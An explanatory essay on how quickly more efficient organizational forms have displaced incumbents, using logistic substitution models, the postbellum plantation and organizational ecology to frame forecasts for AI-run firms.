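# How fast more efficient kinds of firms have displaced incumbents, and what that implies for AI-run firms

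## What it means for one kind of firm to displace another

Two firms can sell the same goods and still differ in who owns them, who works in them and how they make decisions. One grocer may be a family with a single shop, and another a company with four hundred branches whose head office chooses the stock and sets the prices. If customers move from family shops to the branches until the branches have most of the trade, one kind of firm has displaced another. This has happened many times in economic history. Some kinds of firm took over a market within a few years, while others needed a century or stalled partway. Economists and technologists now ask how fast firms run by AI systems could displace existing ones. The answer depends on what counts as a kind of firm and what counts as spreading.

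### Organizational form and efficiency

An organizational form is a way of owning, staffing and running a business that many firms share and that sets them apart from others in the same market. The incumbent form is the one that holds most of a market when a new one enters. Displacement is the shift of market share from firms of the incumbent form to firms of the new form.

These are working definitions, because scholars have never agreed on better ones. The study of forms belongs mainly to organizational ecology, a branch of sociology that applies models from population biology to organizations. Michael Hannan and John Freeman, whose 1977 article launched the field, defined a population as all the organizations within some boundary that have a common form (quoted in Managing Research Library, *populations of organizations*). That definition left open what a form is. Hsu and Hannan wrote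 in *Identities, Genres, and Organizational Forms* (2005) that the concept still had no clear specification. They noted that most researchers default to industry categories, such as banks or newspapers, because the archives are sorted that way.

Hsu and Hannan themselves propose defining a form by other people's expectations. Customers, investors, regulators and employees share rules about what a certain kind of organization should be like, and they think less of one that breaks them. For example, the rules of classical French cuisine call for a very long menu and a chef who is a background employee of the owner, while those of nouvelle cuisine call for a short menu and a chef who is in charge. An industry category would group both kinds of restaurant together, just as it groups chains with family grocers, so it can't show one kind displacing the other. Anyone estimating displacement therefore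 has to sort firms by some feature of how they are run, and the result depends on how they are sorted. Chains might appear to hold half of a market if a chain means two shops or more, but very little of it if a chain means fifty or more.

One kind of firm is more efficient than another if it produces the same output at lower cost. High profit is poor evidence of this, because a firm can also earn it through market power, a subsidy or lighter regulation. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately, which let them compare physical productivity (units of output for a given input) with revenue productivity (money earned for a given input). Producers with high physical productivity tended to charge less, while those with high revenue productivity tended to charge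 more. Revenue data alone can therefore make a producer that charges high prices look efficient, and a newcomer that charges low prices look less efficient than it is.

A firm's cost advantage can also come from regulation rather than efficiency. *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (Davis, 2026) reports that the food-delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million drivers who are not employees. The US federal minimum wage does not cover such contractors. As an invented example, suppose a delivery costs an ordinary courier firm $10 and a platform $8, and $1.50 of the difference comes from lower pay for the same hours of driving. That $1.50 is a transfer from drivers to the platform or its customers, and only the other 50 cents, perhaps saved by better routing, is efficiency. The platform may take the market whatever the source of its advantage, but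 a change in labor law could remove three quarters of that advantage. A forecast that treated the whole $2 as efficiency would miss this.

### Four ways for a form to gain share

*Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990) describes the evolution of organizational forms in terms of the rates at which organizations are founded, die and change form. These rates correspond to three channels: entry, exit and conversion. In conversion, an existing firm switches from the incumbent form to the new one instead of being replaced by another firm. Explaining changes in market share requires a fourth channel, growth, because firms that already have the new form may expand faster than the rest.

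In a hypothetical market, 100 shops each sell $1 million of goods a year. Twenty have the new form and 80 have the incumbent form, so the new form starts with 20% of sales. Total spending stays at $100 million a year. Any of the four channels alone can raise the new form's share of sales to 50%.

| Channel | What happens | Shops of new form | Shops of incumbent form | New form's share of shops | New form's share of sales |
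|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 60 shops of the new form open, and average sales fall to $625,000 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| Exit | 60 shops of the incumbent form close, and the other 40 grow to $2.5 million each | 20 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Growth | Shops of the new form grow to $2.5 million each, and the others shrink to $625,000 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 50% |
| Conversion | 30 shops change from the incumbent form to the new one | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |

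In every row the ratio of the new form's sales to all other sales rises from 1:4 to 1:1, and the speed of the change is the yearly increase in the logarithm of that ratio. The change would not show up in a count of shops under growth, or in a record of openings and closures under conversion. Real markets mix the channels. New shops open and undercut the old ones, some of which close while others copy the newcomers.

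Conversion is the easiest channel for owners, since all 100 shops are still trading at the end, but it may be no easier on workers than the others. Suppose an incumbent shop needs ten workers for each $1 million of sales and a shop of the new form needs six. The market begins with 920 jobs (80 × 10 plus 20 × 6). After 30 shops convert, it has 800 (50 × 10 plus 50 × 6), and each converted shop has let four people go. The other channels also end at 800 jobs, because staffing in this example depends only on sales and form, but they differ in how many people lose or change jobs along the way. Under exit, 600 people lose their jobs when their shops close, and the surviving shops hire 480. Lower prices could soften the overall loss. If both forms ended up selling 15% more, employment would return to 920.

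### A technology can spread without the form

Firms can adopt a new machine quickly without changing how they are run. Electricity is the standard example. Slate's *The shock of the new* (2007), drawing on the work of the economic historian Paul David, describes steam-powered factories built many floors high around one huge engine, which turned every machine through belts moving at the same speed. An owner could replace the steam engine with an electric motor and leave the shafts, belts and floors as they were. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

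The larger gains came with a motor on each machine, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. The change reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but Devine gives more weight to the extra output that manufacturers got from the same capital and labor. Factories were laid out differently, but the firms that owned them could keep their shareholders, foremen and hiring habits. The half century therefore measures how long it took to reorganize production around a technology. It doesn't directly measure how fast one kind of firm displaces another, though people often use it that way.

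AI tools have already spread much further than any change in how firms are run, so it would be a serious mistake to count every firm that uses AI as a new kind of firm. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the executives' firms were using AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, and AI systems have improved a great deal since. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% on average and to cut employment by 0.7%.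 They would hardly have forecast such small changes if they had thought AI was about to take over the running of their firms.

### What counts as an AI-run firm

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most operating and management decisions, while people at most set its direction and approve major steps. The definition doesn't depend on how much software the firm owns or how many people it employs.

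In *AI is the Strategy*, Bohnsack and de Wet (2025) describe something very close to an AI-run firm, which they call an autonomous business model, and the stages that lead to it. At first, people make all the decisions. The firm then uses AI to support selected functions, and later lets AI lead daily operations while people supervise and step in selectively. At the last stage, people keep only high-level strategy and oversight. Assembly lines and accounting software do not make a firm autonomous in this sense, because people still make the big decisions. Their example of the second stage is the airline Ryanair, where algorithms adjust fares in real time but managers choose where to expand and how to respond to a price war.

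It is hardest to tell whether a firm is AI-run when people still formally approve its decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a proposal for what AI developers should disclose about their own research, separates direction-setting (choosing which questions to pursue and which experiments to run) from authorization (the decision to go ahead or stop). Similarly, a retailer sets direction when it chooses next year's product range and authorizes that choice when it approves the budget. Under the proposal, companies would also show how their staff avoid rubber-stamping what AI agents put forward. If a firm's managers formally make every decision but approve whatever the AI system recommends, the firm is AI-run, whatever its organization chart shows. No business register records this, so an outsider would struggle to detect it.

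Several other kinds of firm are easy to confuse with the AI-run firm. Betsy Vereckey of the MIT Sloan School of Management describes the "AI-driven enterprise", which uses AI in every function from its first day and measures itself by revenue per employee, but people may still make all its important decisions. The one-person firm is more similar to an AI-run firm. *Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) points out that a solo founder with many AI employees would have a very different structure from an incumbent with thousands of human ones, so the one-person firm may well count as a separate kind of firm. But if the founder decides what to sell, which customers to pursue and when to cut prices, a person is running it. A delivery company with thousands of human drivers could be AI-run if AI systems handled its pricing, hiring and planning.

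The start-up Swan AI is a borderline case. In March 2025, when the company consisted of three founders, its chief executive, Amos Bar-Joseph, announced that it aimed to reach $30 million in yearly recurring revenue without hiring anyone else, using more than twenty AI agents. The agents it sells to other businesses find potential customers, write to them and book meetings. Bohnsack and de Wet place the company near full autonomy because of that service. It probably doesn't meet the definition used here, since the founders' team still develops the product, checks its quality and wins the clients.

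The most extreme kind of AI-run firm has no human workers or managers, and Davis calls it an algorithmic corporation. A forecast for AI-run firms in general doesn't depend on such firms emerging. The definition also doesn't assume that AI-run firms are more efficient, which early trials have only begun to test.

### Why people ask about speed

AI-run firms might displace incumbents unusually fast because their workers could be copied. A human firm cannot duplicate its people, so its methods spread slowly, through hiring, training and imitation. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a firm made of AI systems could copy its best engineers, its managers and whole teams that work well together, and that the market would therefore select such firms at unprecedented speed. He gave the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Chatterji and colleagues argue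 more cautiously that new ways of working normally take years to build up inside a firm, and that AI agents able to develop them on their own would shorten that time. Incumbents would face costly reorganization while entrants started from nothing, which favors new firms. Yet large firms might have better access to computing power and closer ties to the companies that supply AI models, which would favor converting existing firms. The speed matters to workers who would need new jobs, to owners deciding whether to convert, and to governments, which usually legislate more slowly than firms reorganize.

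What matters to governments is the governance window, the time between when people can see a new form spreading and when it has become too entrenched to reshape at acceptable cost. The online scenario *Looking back from 2041* illustrates the idea, though its author offers it as one possible path, not a prediction. In the scenario, the first fully automated corporations appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. Slow adopters of AI go out of business over the mid and late 2030s. The United States and the European Union pass laws on the liability of AI service providers only after scandals in 2036, and by 2041 AI systems essentially run a clear majority of new companies.

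Scholars disagree about how much a government could do inside the window. Davis quotes the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who thinks algorithmic control is virtually impossible to regulate because jurisdictions compete for company registrations and companies can easily move between them. Davis is more hopeful, and suggests among other things that company law could require companies to disclose their owners and directors, so that only humans qualify. Such a rule would restrict algorithmic corporations but do much less about an established company that converts and keeps its human board. In the 2041 scenario, most countries still require human directors, but those directors increasingly let AI systems do the work.

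## How to measure the spread of a new form and calculate its speed

To calculate how fast a form is spreading, an analyst needs its share of a market on at least two dates and a curve that connects them. The steps, in order, are to define the form, choose the market, choose what to count (firms, workers, sales or output), choose the start and end dates, fit the curve, and report how wrong the answer could be. The choices made before fitting the curve take most of the work and often affect the answer more than the curve does.

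The plantation of the American South is a hard test case because historians have drawn opposite conclusions from its plentiful records. Before the Civil War, enslaved people worked its fields in gangs under overseers. After emancipation, most planters tried to carry on with paid gangs, but by 1880 most black farmers were working small plots, often in return for a share of the crop. Ruef (2004), in *The Demise of an Organizational Form*, reports that large estates held about a third of Southern cropland in 1860. By 1880 plantations made up less than 1% of farms in the cotton area and had 8% of its cropland. These two shares of cropland may not be comparable, because the first covers large estates across the South and the second covers plantations in the cotton area. A speed calculated from the apparent fall from 33% to 8% in twenty years could therefore mislead.

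### Defining the form

Ruef defines a plantation as a farm of 500 acres or more that its owner operates rather than rents to tenants, and that relies heavily on hired or enslaved labor. A planter who began paying wages in 1865 therefore still had a plantation, but one who divided the same land among tenant families did not. Plantations had almost vanished by 1880 under this definition.

The historian John Hope Franklin concluded in 1961 that no significant breakup of the plantation system had taken place. Ruef attributes the disagreement to the different evidence each of them considered. Franklin looked at the standing of planters, who in 1880 were still the most respected members of Southern society and in many ways the most powerful. Defining the plantation by ownership leads to the same conclusion, because sharecropping split up the management of the land but left planters owning it. Neither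 view depends on a factual mistake. The same problem would arise with AI-run firms. If an established company handed its management to AI systems but kept its shareholders, a definition based on ownership would show no change.

Brannen (1924), in *Relation of Land Tenure to Plantation Organization*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, used a third definition, which gives a different answer. It treated a plantation as one continuous tract under one management that controlled the labor and the products, even if tenants worked it in separate plots. Census officials had counted every tenant's plot as a separate farm. By Brannen's definition, 325 Southern counties still had 22,157 tenant plantations in 1910, totaling 19.2 million acres, about as much farmland as Michigan had. Brannen estimated that the South also had about 5,300 plantations worked mainly by wage hands, and only these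 resemble those Ruef counted.

Even the count of tenant plantations depends on whether those with incomplete census reports are included. *An American Dilemma*, a study of race relations in the United States, gives 39,000 plantations for the same counties and year. The difference between that figure and Brannen's almost exactly matches the 16,916 plantations Brannen left out because their reports were incomplete. Brannen could not say whether the system was growing or shrinking, partly because there were "no fixed standards" for measuring it.

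The practical rule is to write down the definition before looking at the shares, then recalculate them with at least one alternative. Sometimes the change makes little difference. Ruef found that lowering the threshold to 200 acres and requiring that hired workers do much of the work left the postwar estimates virtually the same. The result was far more sensitive to whether a tenanted estate counted as a plantation than to the minimum acreage.

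### Choosing the market, the measure and the dates

The figure for plantations' share of cropland covers the whole South in 1860 (a third) but only the cotton area in 1880 (8%). Plantations were concentrated in the cotton area, so their share there in 1860 was presumably above a third and fell more steeply than the two figures suggest.

The definition of a plantation also changes between the two figures. The 1860 figure covers large estates. The 1880 figure comes from the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, who used a stricter test for labor. According to *Estimating the Importance of the Plantation System to Southern Agriculture in 1880* (Virts, 1987), they required at least 200 acres in crops, more than 98 weeks of hired labor, and hired workers for at least 60% of the labor the farm needed. To calculate a speed, an analyst has to keep both the market and the definition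 constant, or at least say which one changed.

What to count depends on the question. Plantations, for example, could make up under 1% of farms but have 8% of cropland because they were much larger than other farms. A count of firms shows how many owners have switched. *Technical change and the rate of imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) used such a count to study how quickly firms in four industries took up twelve innovations. Sales or output show how much of the market the new form has, and a count of workers is more useful to a government worried about jobs. One form's share of firms can't be compared with another form's share of sales.

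A good start date is the first year in which the new form reaches a fixed share, such as 1% or 5%, because that rule can be applied equally to forms that succeeded and forms that failed. Starting from the first firm of a new kind is usually too early, because one firm can survive for decades without a second. Starting from the "takeoff" is worse, because nobody can identify a takeoff until it has succeeded. The end date should be the latest one with comparable data. For the plantation, the available dates are the census years, and each has problems. The 1870 census has well-known shortcomings. The published 1880 tables combine cropland with pasture and woodland, so Ruef took the 1880 figures from a sample of 11,202 individual farm records in 73 counties.

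### The logistic curve

Let x be the new form's share of the market, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let t be time in years. The usual model of its spread is

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)

The new form's share grows slowly at first, when few firms have the form, and slowly at the end, when few customers remain with the old one. It grows fastest when it reaches one half, at a rate of s/4 a year, where the constant s is the displacement rate.

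To solve the equation, divide both sides by x(1 − x). Since 1/[x(1 − x)] equals 1/x + 1/(1 − x), this gives

(1/x + 1/(1 − x)) dx = s dt

and integrating both sides gives

ln[x/(1 − x)] = st + C

where C is a constant that depends on the starting share. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the new form's share divided by the share of everyone else. Plotted against time, the share itself follows an S-shaped curve, while its log-odds rise in a straight line with slope s. If t₅₀ is the year in which the new form reaches half the market, the curve is

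x = 1/(1 + e^(−s(t − t₅₀)))

Because the log-odds rise in a straight line with slope s per year, the time between two shares is the difference in their log-odds divided by s. The log-odds are −2.197 at a share of 10% and +2.197 at 90%, so the takeover time is 4.39/s years. Going from 1% to 50% takes slightly longer, 4.60/s years, because the log-odds rise from −4.595 to zero.

More simply, s is the difference between two growth rates. If sales by firms of the new form grow 20% a year and all other sales grow 4%, s is ln(1.20) − ln(1.04), or about 0.14. Growth in the market as a whole cancels out, which is why shares often follow a smoother path than sales. Evolutionary theorists call this relationship the replicator equation.

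John Fisher and Robert Pry brought this method into technological forecasting in 1971. They collected data on 17 cases in which one product or process replaced another, and found that the log-odds rose in a nearly straight line. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) reproduces their results, including the eight cases below. The values of s are calculated here from the takeover times.

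| New product or process | What it replaced | Takeover time (years) | s | Year of 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent (Japan) | Soap | 8.25 | 0.53 | 1962 |
| Detergent (United States) | Soap | 8.75 | 0.50 | 1951 |
| Basic oxygen steel furnace | Open-hearth furnace | 10.5 | 0.42 | 1968 |
| Plastic in cars | Metal | 16 | 0.27 | 1981 |
| Titanium dioxide paint pigment | Lead and zinc pigments | 26 | 0.17 | 1949 |
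| Open-hearth steel | Bessemer steel | 42 | 0.10 | 1907 |
| Margarine | Butter | 56 | 0.08 | 1957 |
| Synthetic rubber | Natural rubber | 58 | 0.08 | 1956 |

The median of all 17 takeover times is 26 years. Later research has repeatedly found the S-shape, and *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) describes the evidence for it as large and consistent. But nearly all the entries in the table are products, materials and processes, which can spread without changing the kind of firm that uses them, as electric motors did. It may therefore be a poor guide to organizational forms.

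### Why the rate differs between cases

The curve describes a displacement but doesn't explain why s is 0.5 in one market and 0.08 in another. Mansfield had studied that question ten years before Fisher and Pry. According to Peterka and Fleck, he found that firms imitated an innovation faster when it was more profitable and more slowly when it required a larger investment.

Peterka derived a formula with the same two ingredients. Suppose old and new producers sell at the same price and expand only by reinvesting their profits, and that each extra unit of yearly output requires k dollars of new capital. A producer then grows at a yearly rate of (price − unit cost)/k. Subtracting the old producers' growth rate from the new producers' makes the price drop out:

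s = (old unit cost − new unit cost)/k

If the new method saves $2 a unit and each unit of yearly capacity costs $20, s is 0.10 and the takeover time is 44 years. If capacity costs only $10, s doubles and the takeover time halves. So a method that offers a modest saving can spread quickly where capacity is cheap to add.

The formula makes the strong assumption that the ratio of the cost advantage to the cost of capacity stays roughly constant for decades. The introduction to Peterka and Fleck's volume describes this as a possible weak point. The formula also leaves out continuing support from outside investors, who can pay for growth long before a newcomer makes a profit. Fleck's model in the same volume treats the spread of a technology as social learning, but its key parameters can only be measured after the spread has begun. Anyone forecasting a form that has barely appeared must therefore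 use a rate from other cases or calculate one from costs.

### A worked example

Suppose a new kind of firm goes from 5% of sales to 20% in ten years. Its log-odds rise by 1.56, from ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 to ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. So s is 0.156 per year, and the takeover time is 4.39/0.156, or 28 years. On this path, the new form would reach 50% of sales about nine years after the last observation.

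That calculation assumes that the new form will eventually take the whole market. Many forms level off earlier, because some customers prefer the old kind of firm or the law protects it. If the share can't rise above a ceiling K, the equation becomes dx/dt = s·x(1 − x/K), and the quantity that rises in a straight line is ln[x/(K − x)]. With a ceiling of 40%, this quantity rises from ln(5/35), or −1.95, to ln(20/20), or zero. That gives an s of 0.195 and a takeover time of 23 years, measured from 4% to 36% of the market, which is 10% to 90% of the final share.

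| Assumed ceiling | s | Takeover time | Share in year 5 | Share in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.156 | 28 years | 10.3% | 54% |
| 40% | 0.195 | 23 years | 11.0% | 35% |
| 25% | 0.277 | 16 years | 12.5% | 25% |

All three curves pass through 5% at the start and 20% in year 10. A lower ceiling gives a higher s and a shorter takeover time, although the new form ends up with less of the market. A short takeover time therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the ceiling.

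With more than two observations, an analyst would calculate the log-odds for each year and fit a straight line by least squares, so that one bad year matters less. But errors in small shares still have a large effect, because a mistake of one percentage point moves the log-odds more than three times as far at a share of 5% as at 20%. If the first share in the example could be anything from 4% to 6%, and the last anything from 18% to 22%, the takeover time could be anywhere from 23 to 36 years, even with a ceiling known to be 100%. A useful report gives that range and shows how it changes under other ceilings, definitions and start dates, because the regression's standard error doesn't account for those choices.

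### How errors show up

An unknown ceiling is the most common problem, because early data contain almost no information about it. In year 5 of the example, the curve with a 40% ceiling is only 0.7 percentage points above the curve with no ceiling, a difference too small for most market surveys to detect. By year 20 the gap is 19 points. A log-odds line that starts to flatten suggests a ceiling. If the true ceiling were 40% and an analyst assumed 100%, the measured s would fall from 0.156 in the first decade to 0.077 in the second.

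The ceiling can also move. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, compared two logistic models of the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States. The model that allowed the ceiling to shift, the technology to improve and farmers to abandon the new varieties fitted the data better than the one that held these fixed. The curve can be asymmetrical too. Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, let the strength of imitation change over time, so that the fastest growth could come before or after the halfway point. But such models have more parameters to estimate, and several of them may fit a short series equally well.

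A start date chosen with hindsight makes a displacement look faster than it was. Suppose the form in the example had spent 15 years getting from 1% to 5% before the measured decade began. Over the full 25 years, s would be 0.128 and the takeover time 34 years instead of 28. An analyst can check for this by adding the earlier years and seeing whether the slope falls. It is also a mistake to compare accounts that begin at different shares. On the same curve, with s at 0.156, a form takes about 14 years to go from 10% to 50% and nearly 30 to go from 1% to 50%.

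Forecasts fitted only to early data sometimes work. The physicist Cesare Marchetti used figures from before 1940 to project oil's share of US energy use up to 1970, and Peterka and Fleck report that the projection was accurate to within 1%. They ran a similar test, in which they fitted curves to the world's use of wood, coal, oil and gas from 1930 to 1950 and extended them forward and backward in time. In both tests, the outcome was already known and people had been burning the fuels for decades. Fisher and Pry's forecast for plastic in cars did less well. They published it ten years before its projected midpoint of 1981, and cars are still made mostly of metal. The later fit to online sales raises the same difficulty for a form of business.

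A one-off shock shows up as a step in the line. The main outliers in Fisher and Pry's data come from synthetic rubber, because a large effort to promote it during the Second World War pushed its share off the trend. In the worked example, suppose a wartime shortage had raised the new form's share from 10% to 15% in a single year. The other nine years would give an s of only 0.122 and a takeover time of 36 years. If the customers stayed, the jump belongs in the history, but projecting it forward would wrongly assume a similar shortage every decade.

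### The plantation's speed and its cause

The plantation's log-odds fell by 0.087 a year on the quoted land figures, 33% and 8%. At that rate, going from 90% of a market to 10% would take 50 years. Ruef's farm counts are more consistent, at least for the first decade. Across 1,091 counties, plantations made up an average of 3.8% of farms in 1860 and 1.8% in 1870, a fall of 0.077 a year, which would take 57 years to go from 90% to 10%. But slavery did not end across the South until 1865. If the plantation's share held steady until then, the whole drop took five years, so the rate was 0.154 a year and the time is 29 years. The 1880 average of 1.0% comes from the cotton-area sample, so it does not continue the same series.

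Workers left much faster than the farm counts fell. Ruef used 1,508 interviews with formerly enslaved people, which the federal Works Progress Administration collected in the 1930s. About 46% were still with their former owners a year after emancipation, and 22% in 1870. The log odds of staying therefore fell by 0.28 a year, equivalent to a takeover time of 16 years. The percentage who stayed isn't strictly a market share, since some of those who left went to work on other plantations. Estimates of the takeover time for this same collapse range from 16 to 57 years, depending on what the analyst counts and which starting date they use.

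There is little sign that small farms were more efficient than the plantations they displaced, although fast displacement usually suggests that the winning form was. Large plantations could spread the cost of equipment, divide up the work and bargain from strength, though some historians think medium-sized farms had the lowest costs. Small family farms had an advantage in labor because they could rely on relatives, while planters had to recruit and supervise workers who wanted to leave. Ruef estimates that between 1860 and 1870 a county lost one plantation for every 160 small farms it gained. Wartime destruction of livestock and machinery explained little of the difference between counties.

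The reasons people gave for leaving also had little to do with pay. Ruef weighted 720 of the interviews to match the occupations of the enslaved population. About 22% had left to reunite their families or to marry, and 19% because of cruelty, dislike of the owner or broken promises. Only 9% had left for better opportunities, 11% had been forced out by circumstances or by the owner, and 37% had stayed. This evidence is limited because the people interviewed were 13 years old on average in 1865, spoke some seventy years later, and appear to have told white interviewers about fewer departures. But a separate analysis of when people left supports the importance of family. Those whose families slavery had broken up left at 1.32 times the rate of those with intact families.

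Planters could have kept more workers by changing how they ran their farms, but many kept gang labor and gave overseers new titles such as "manager" or "agent". The plantation's rate of decline therefore measures how quickly workers withdrew and owners gave in. It would be a poor benchmark for a market where a new kind of firm wins customers by charging less, and an even worse one for firms that need few workers.

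## What organizational ecology says about the survival of incumbents

The organizational ecologists Hannan and Freeman argued in 1977 and 1984 that established organizations seldom change their core features fast enough to keep up with their surroundings. The planters who renamed their overseers and kept working their land with gangs fit this claim. As Singh and Lumsden summarize it, a population of organizations changes mainly because new ones open and old ones close. If so, a new form spreads mainly through this turnover, and few incumbents convert to it. If 5% of incumbents closed each year and no more firms of their kind opened, about half would still be trading after 13 years.

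### Why established firms resist change

The 1984 argument starts from the premise that customers, investors and employees value reliability and accountability. Reliability means that an organization delivers what it promised, on time and at the promised quality, and accountability means that it can justify its decisions. Eastern Airlines, for example, put reliability ahead of efficiency by guaranteeing a seat to every passenger on its shuttle flights. Organizations with these qualities survive more often than others.

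An organization needs settled routines to be reliable and accountable. Staff take years to learn these routines, and suppliers and customers come to depend on them, which makes the routines hard to change. The organizations that survive therefore tend to resist change, and more so as they age. Ecologists call this resistance structural inertia. On this account, inertia is a side effect of what keeps a firm in business, so a well-managed incumbent may have more of it than a badly managed one. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) derived a related theorem from formal assumptions: the median level of inertia in a closed population of organizations rises over time.

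The argument predicts that death rates fall as organizations get older. Singh and Lumsden found that most of the evidence agrees, but they warned that age may stand in for other differences between firms. Suppose half the firms that open in one year are weak and close at a rate of 20% a year, while the other half are strong and close at 5%. The group's death rate is 12.5% in the first year. Ten years later it is 7.3% because most of the weak firms have closed, even though no firm has become more reliable or more set in its ways. Falling death rates are therefore weak evidence of inertia. How old firms respond to something new is better evidence.

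### Evidence that incumbents do change

Old firms bring many new technologies to market. *Why Don't Old Firms Do New Things?* (Crouzet, He and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,876 twentieth-century inventions collected from Wikipedia. A language model judged whether the company that commercialized each one most successfully was less than ten years old. Older firms commercialized a share of the inventions roughly in line with their share of employment, which is about 80%. DuPont was more than a century old when it introduced nylon, and Amazon was an established retailer when it pioneered cloud computing. But new firms led the way in cars, aircraft, semiconductors, software, discount retailing and discount airlines.

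Crouzet and colleagues argue that old firms struggle when an innovation changes how people work. In their model, a firm writes a rule each time it solves a problem, so older firms have more rules. When managers of a new line of business want to do something differently, they have to justify it in committee against the existing rules, which takes time away from production. The firm loses more time if it has more rules or if the new style of work differs more from the old one. Consistent with the model, employees of older companies mention rules and time-wasting meetings more often in online reviews.

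To test the model, they scored occupations on 16 traits, such as attention to detail and innovation, and used patents to predict how each industry's mix of occupations would shift over five years. In industries where the predicted shift in working style was one standard deviation larger, venture capital investment was about 35% higher. Young public companies also grew faster relative to old ones, and neither size nor financial constraints explained the difference. The number of patents in an industry mattered much less, although industries with more breakthrough patents attracted more venture capital.

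The effect on growth is small. The estimates imply that a shift in the mix of jobs one standard deviation larger widens the gap in sales growth between a 5-year-old and a 50-year-old company by about 4.6 percentage points over five years, or 0.9 points a year. If nothing else favored the younger firms, a displacement rate of 0.009 would mean a takeover time of nearly five centuries. But the data cover ordinary shifts between 2003 and 2019, and handing a firm's management to AI systems would presumably be a much larger change.

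Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) offer a related explanation. Firms build expertise in the technologies they have already developed, which leaves emerging ones to young firms. In their model, tighter credit also reduces investment in new technologies more than in mature ones, so a financial crisis could slow the displacement of incumbents.

The evidence supports the claim that incumbents do well when an innovation fits their routines and badly when it requires different ones. A new organizational form nearly always requires different routines. But the evidence contradicts the stronger claim that incumbents can't change. The grocery chain A&P, for example, replaced its small shops with supermarkets.

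### Why new forms start slowly

Ecologists have also studied how density, the number of organizations of a given form, affects openings and closures. *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) describes two opposing effects. One is legitimation, the process by which people come to take a form for granted. While a form is rare, investors are wary of it, customers and suppliers don't understand it, and suitable employees are hard to find. Each new firm makes the next one easier to start, but the hundredth helps much less than the tenth. The other effect is competition for the same customers, workers and capital. It grows faster as density rises, because ten firms make 45 possible pairs of rivals and 100 firms make 4,950. Legitimation is therefore the stronger effect at low density, and competition is stronger at high density.

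As a result, the founding rate first rises with density and then falls, while the death rate first falls and then rises. One way to write this for N firms is

foundings per year = λ₀·e^(aN − bN²)

deaths per firm per year = μ₀·e^(−cN + dN²)

where all the constants are positive. Foundings peak when N is a/2b, and the death rate is lowest when N is c/2d. For illustration, let λ₀ be 1, a 0.06, b 0.0003, μ₀ 0.10, c 0.02 and d 0.0001, so that both turning points come at 100 firms.

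| Firms | Foundings per year | Death rate | Deaths per year | Net change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 7.0% | 1.4 | +1.5 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 4.7% | 2.4 | +7.1 |
| 100 | 20.1 | 3.7% | 3.7 | +16.4 |
| 175 | 3.7 | 6.5% | 11.3 | −7.6 |

In this example the population takes about 22 years to grow from zero to 25 firms, but less than two years to grow from 75 to 100. The percentage growth rate also rises, from about 8% a year with 20 firms to 16% with 100. A log-odds line fitted to the early years would therefore understate later growth, whereas overlooking a ceiling would overstate it.

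Carroll reports that the overwhelming majority of tests support these curves, in populations as different as labor unions, newspapers and breweries. The basic model is less accurate after the peak. It predicts that the number of organizations will level off, but the number of American carmakers fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945. Carroll and Hannan tried to explain such collapses by adding a lasting handicap for firms that start when they have many competitors. Many studies have found this handicap, but it is rarely large enough to produce a collapse of that size.

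Researchers also can't be sure that legitimation causes the slow start, because they infer it from the number of firms instead of measuring it. Geroski (2000) points out in *Exploring the Niche Overlaps Between Organizational Ecology and Industrial Economics* that the start may instead be slow because news of a new product takes time to spread by word of mouth, or because customers are waiting for a standard design. Geroski also suspects that firms gain acceptance more from what they sell than from the kind of firm they are. If so, an AI-run firm that sold ordinary bookkeeping might have a shorter slow phase than one that sold something unfamiliar.

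The slow phase may also be shorter in countries that a form reaches late. Carroll describes evidence that European carmakers benefited from the acceptance of car manufacturing in other countries but competed mainly with firms at home.

### Two forms in one market

Density dependence within a single form doesn't show whether a new form will replace an old one. For that, ecologists borrow the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for species that compete for the same food. Let N₁ be the number of firms of the incumbent form and N₂ the number of the new form. Then

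dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

Each r is the rate at which a form would grow in an empty market, and each K is the form's carrying capacity, the number of its firms the market could support without the other form. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the effect of one more new-form firm on incumbents, relative to the effect of one more incumbent. If it is 0.75, four more new-form firms hold incumbents back as much as three more incumbents would. The coefficient α₂₁ measures the effect of incumbents on the new form in the same way. If both coefficients are zero, each form follows its own logistic curve.

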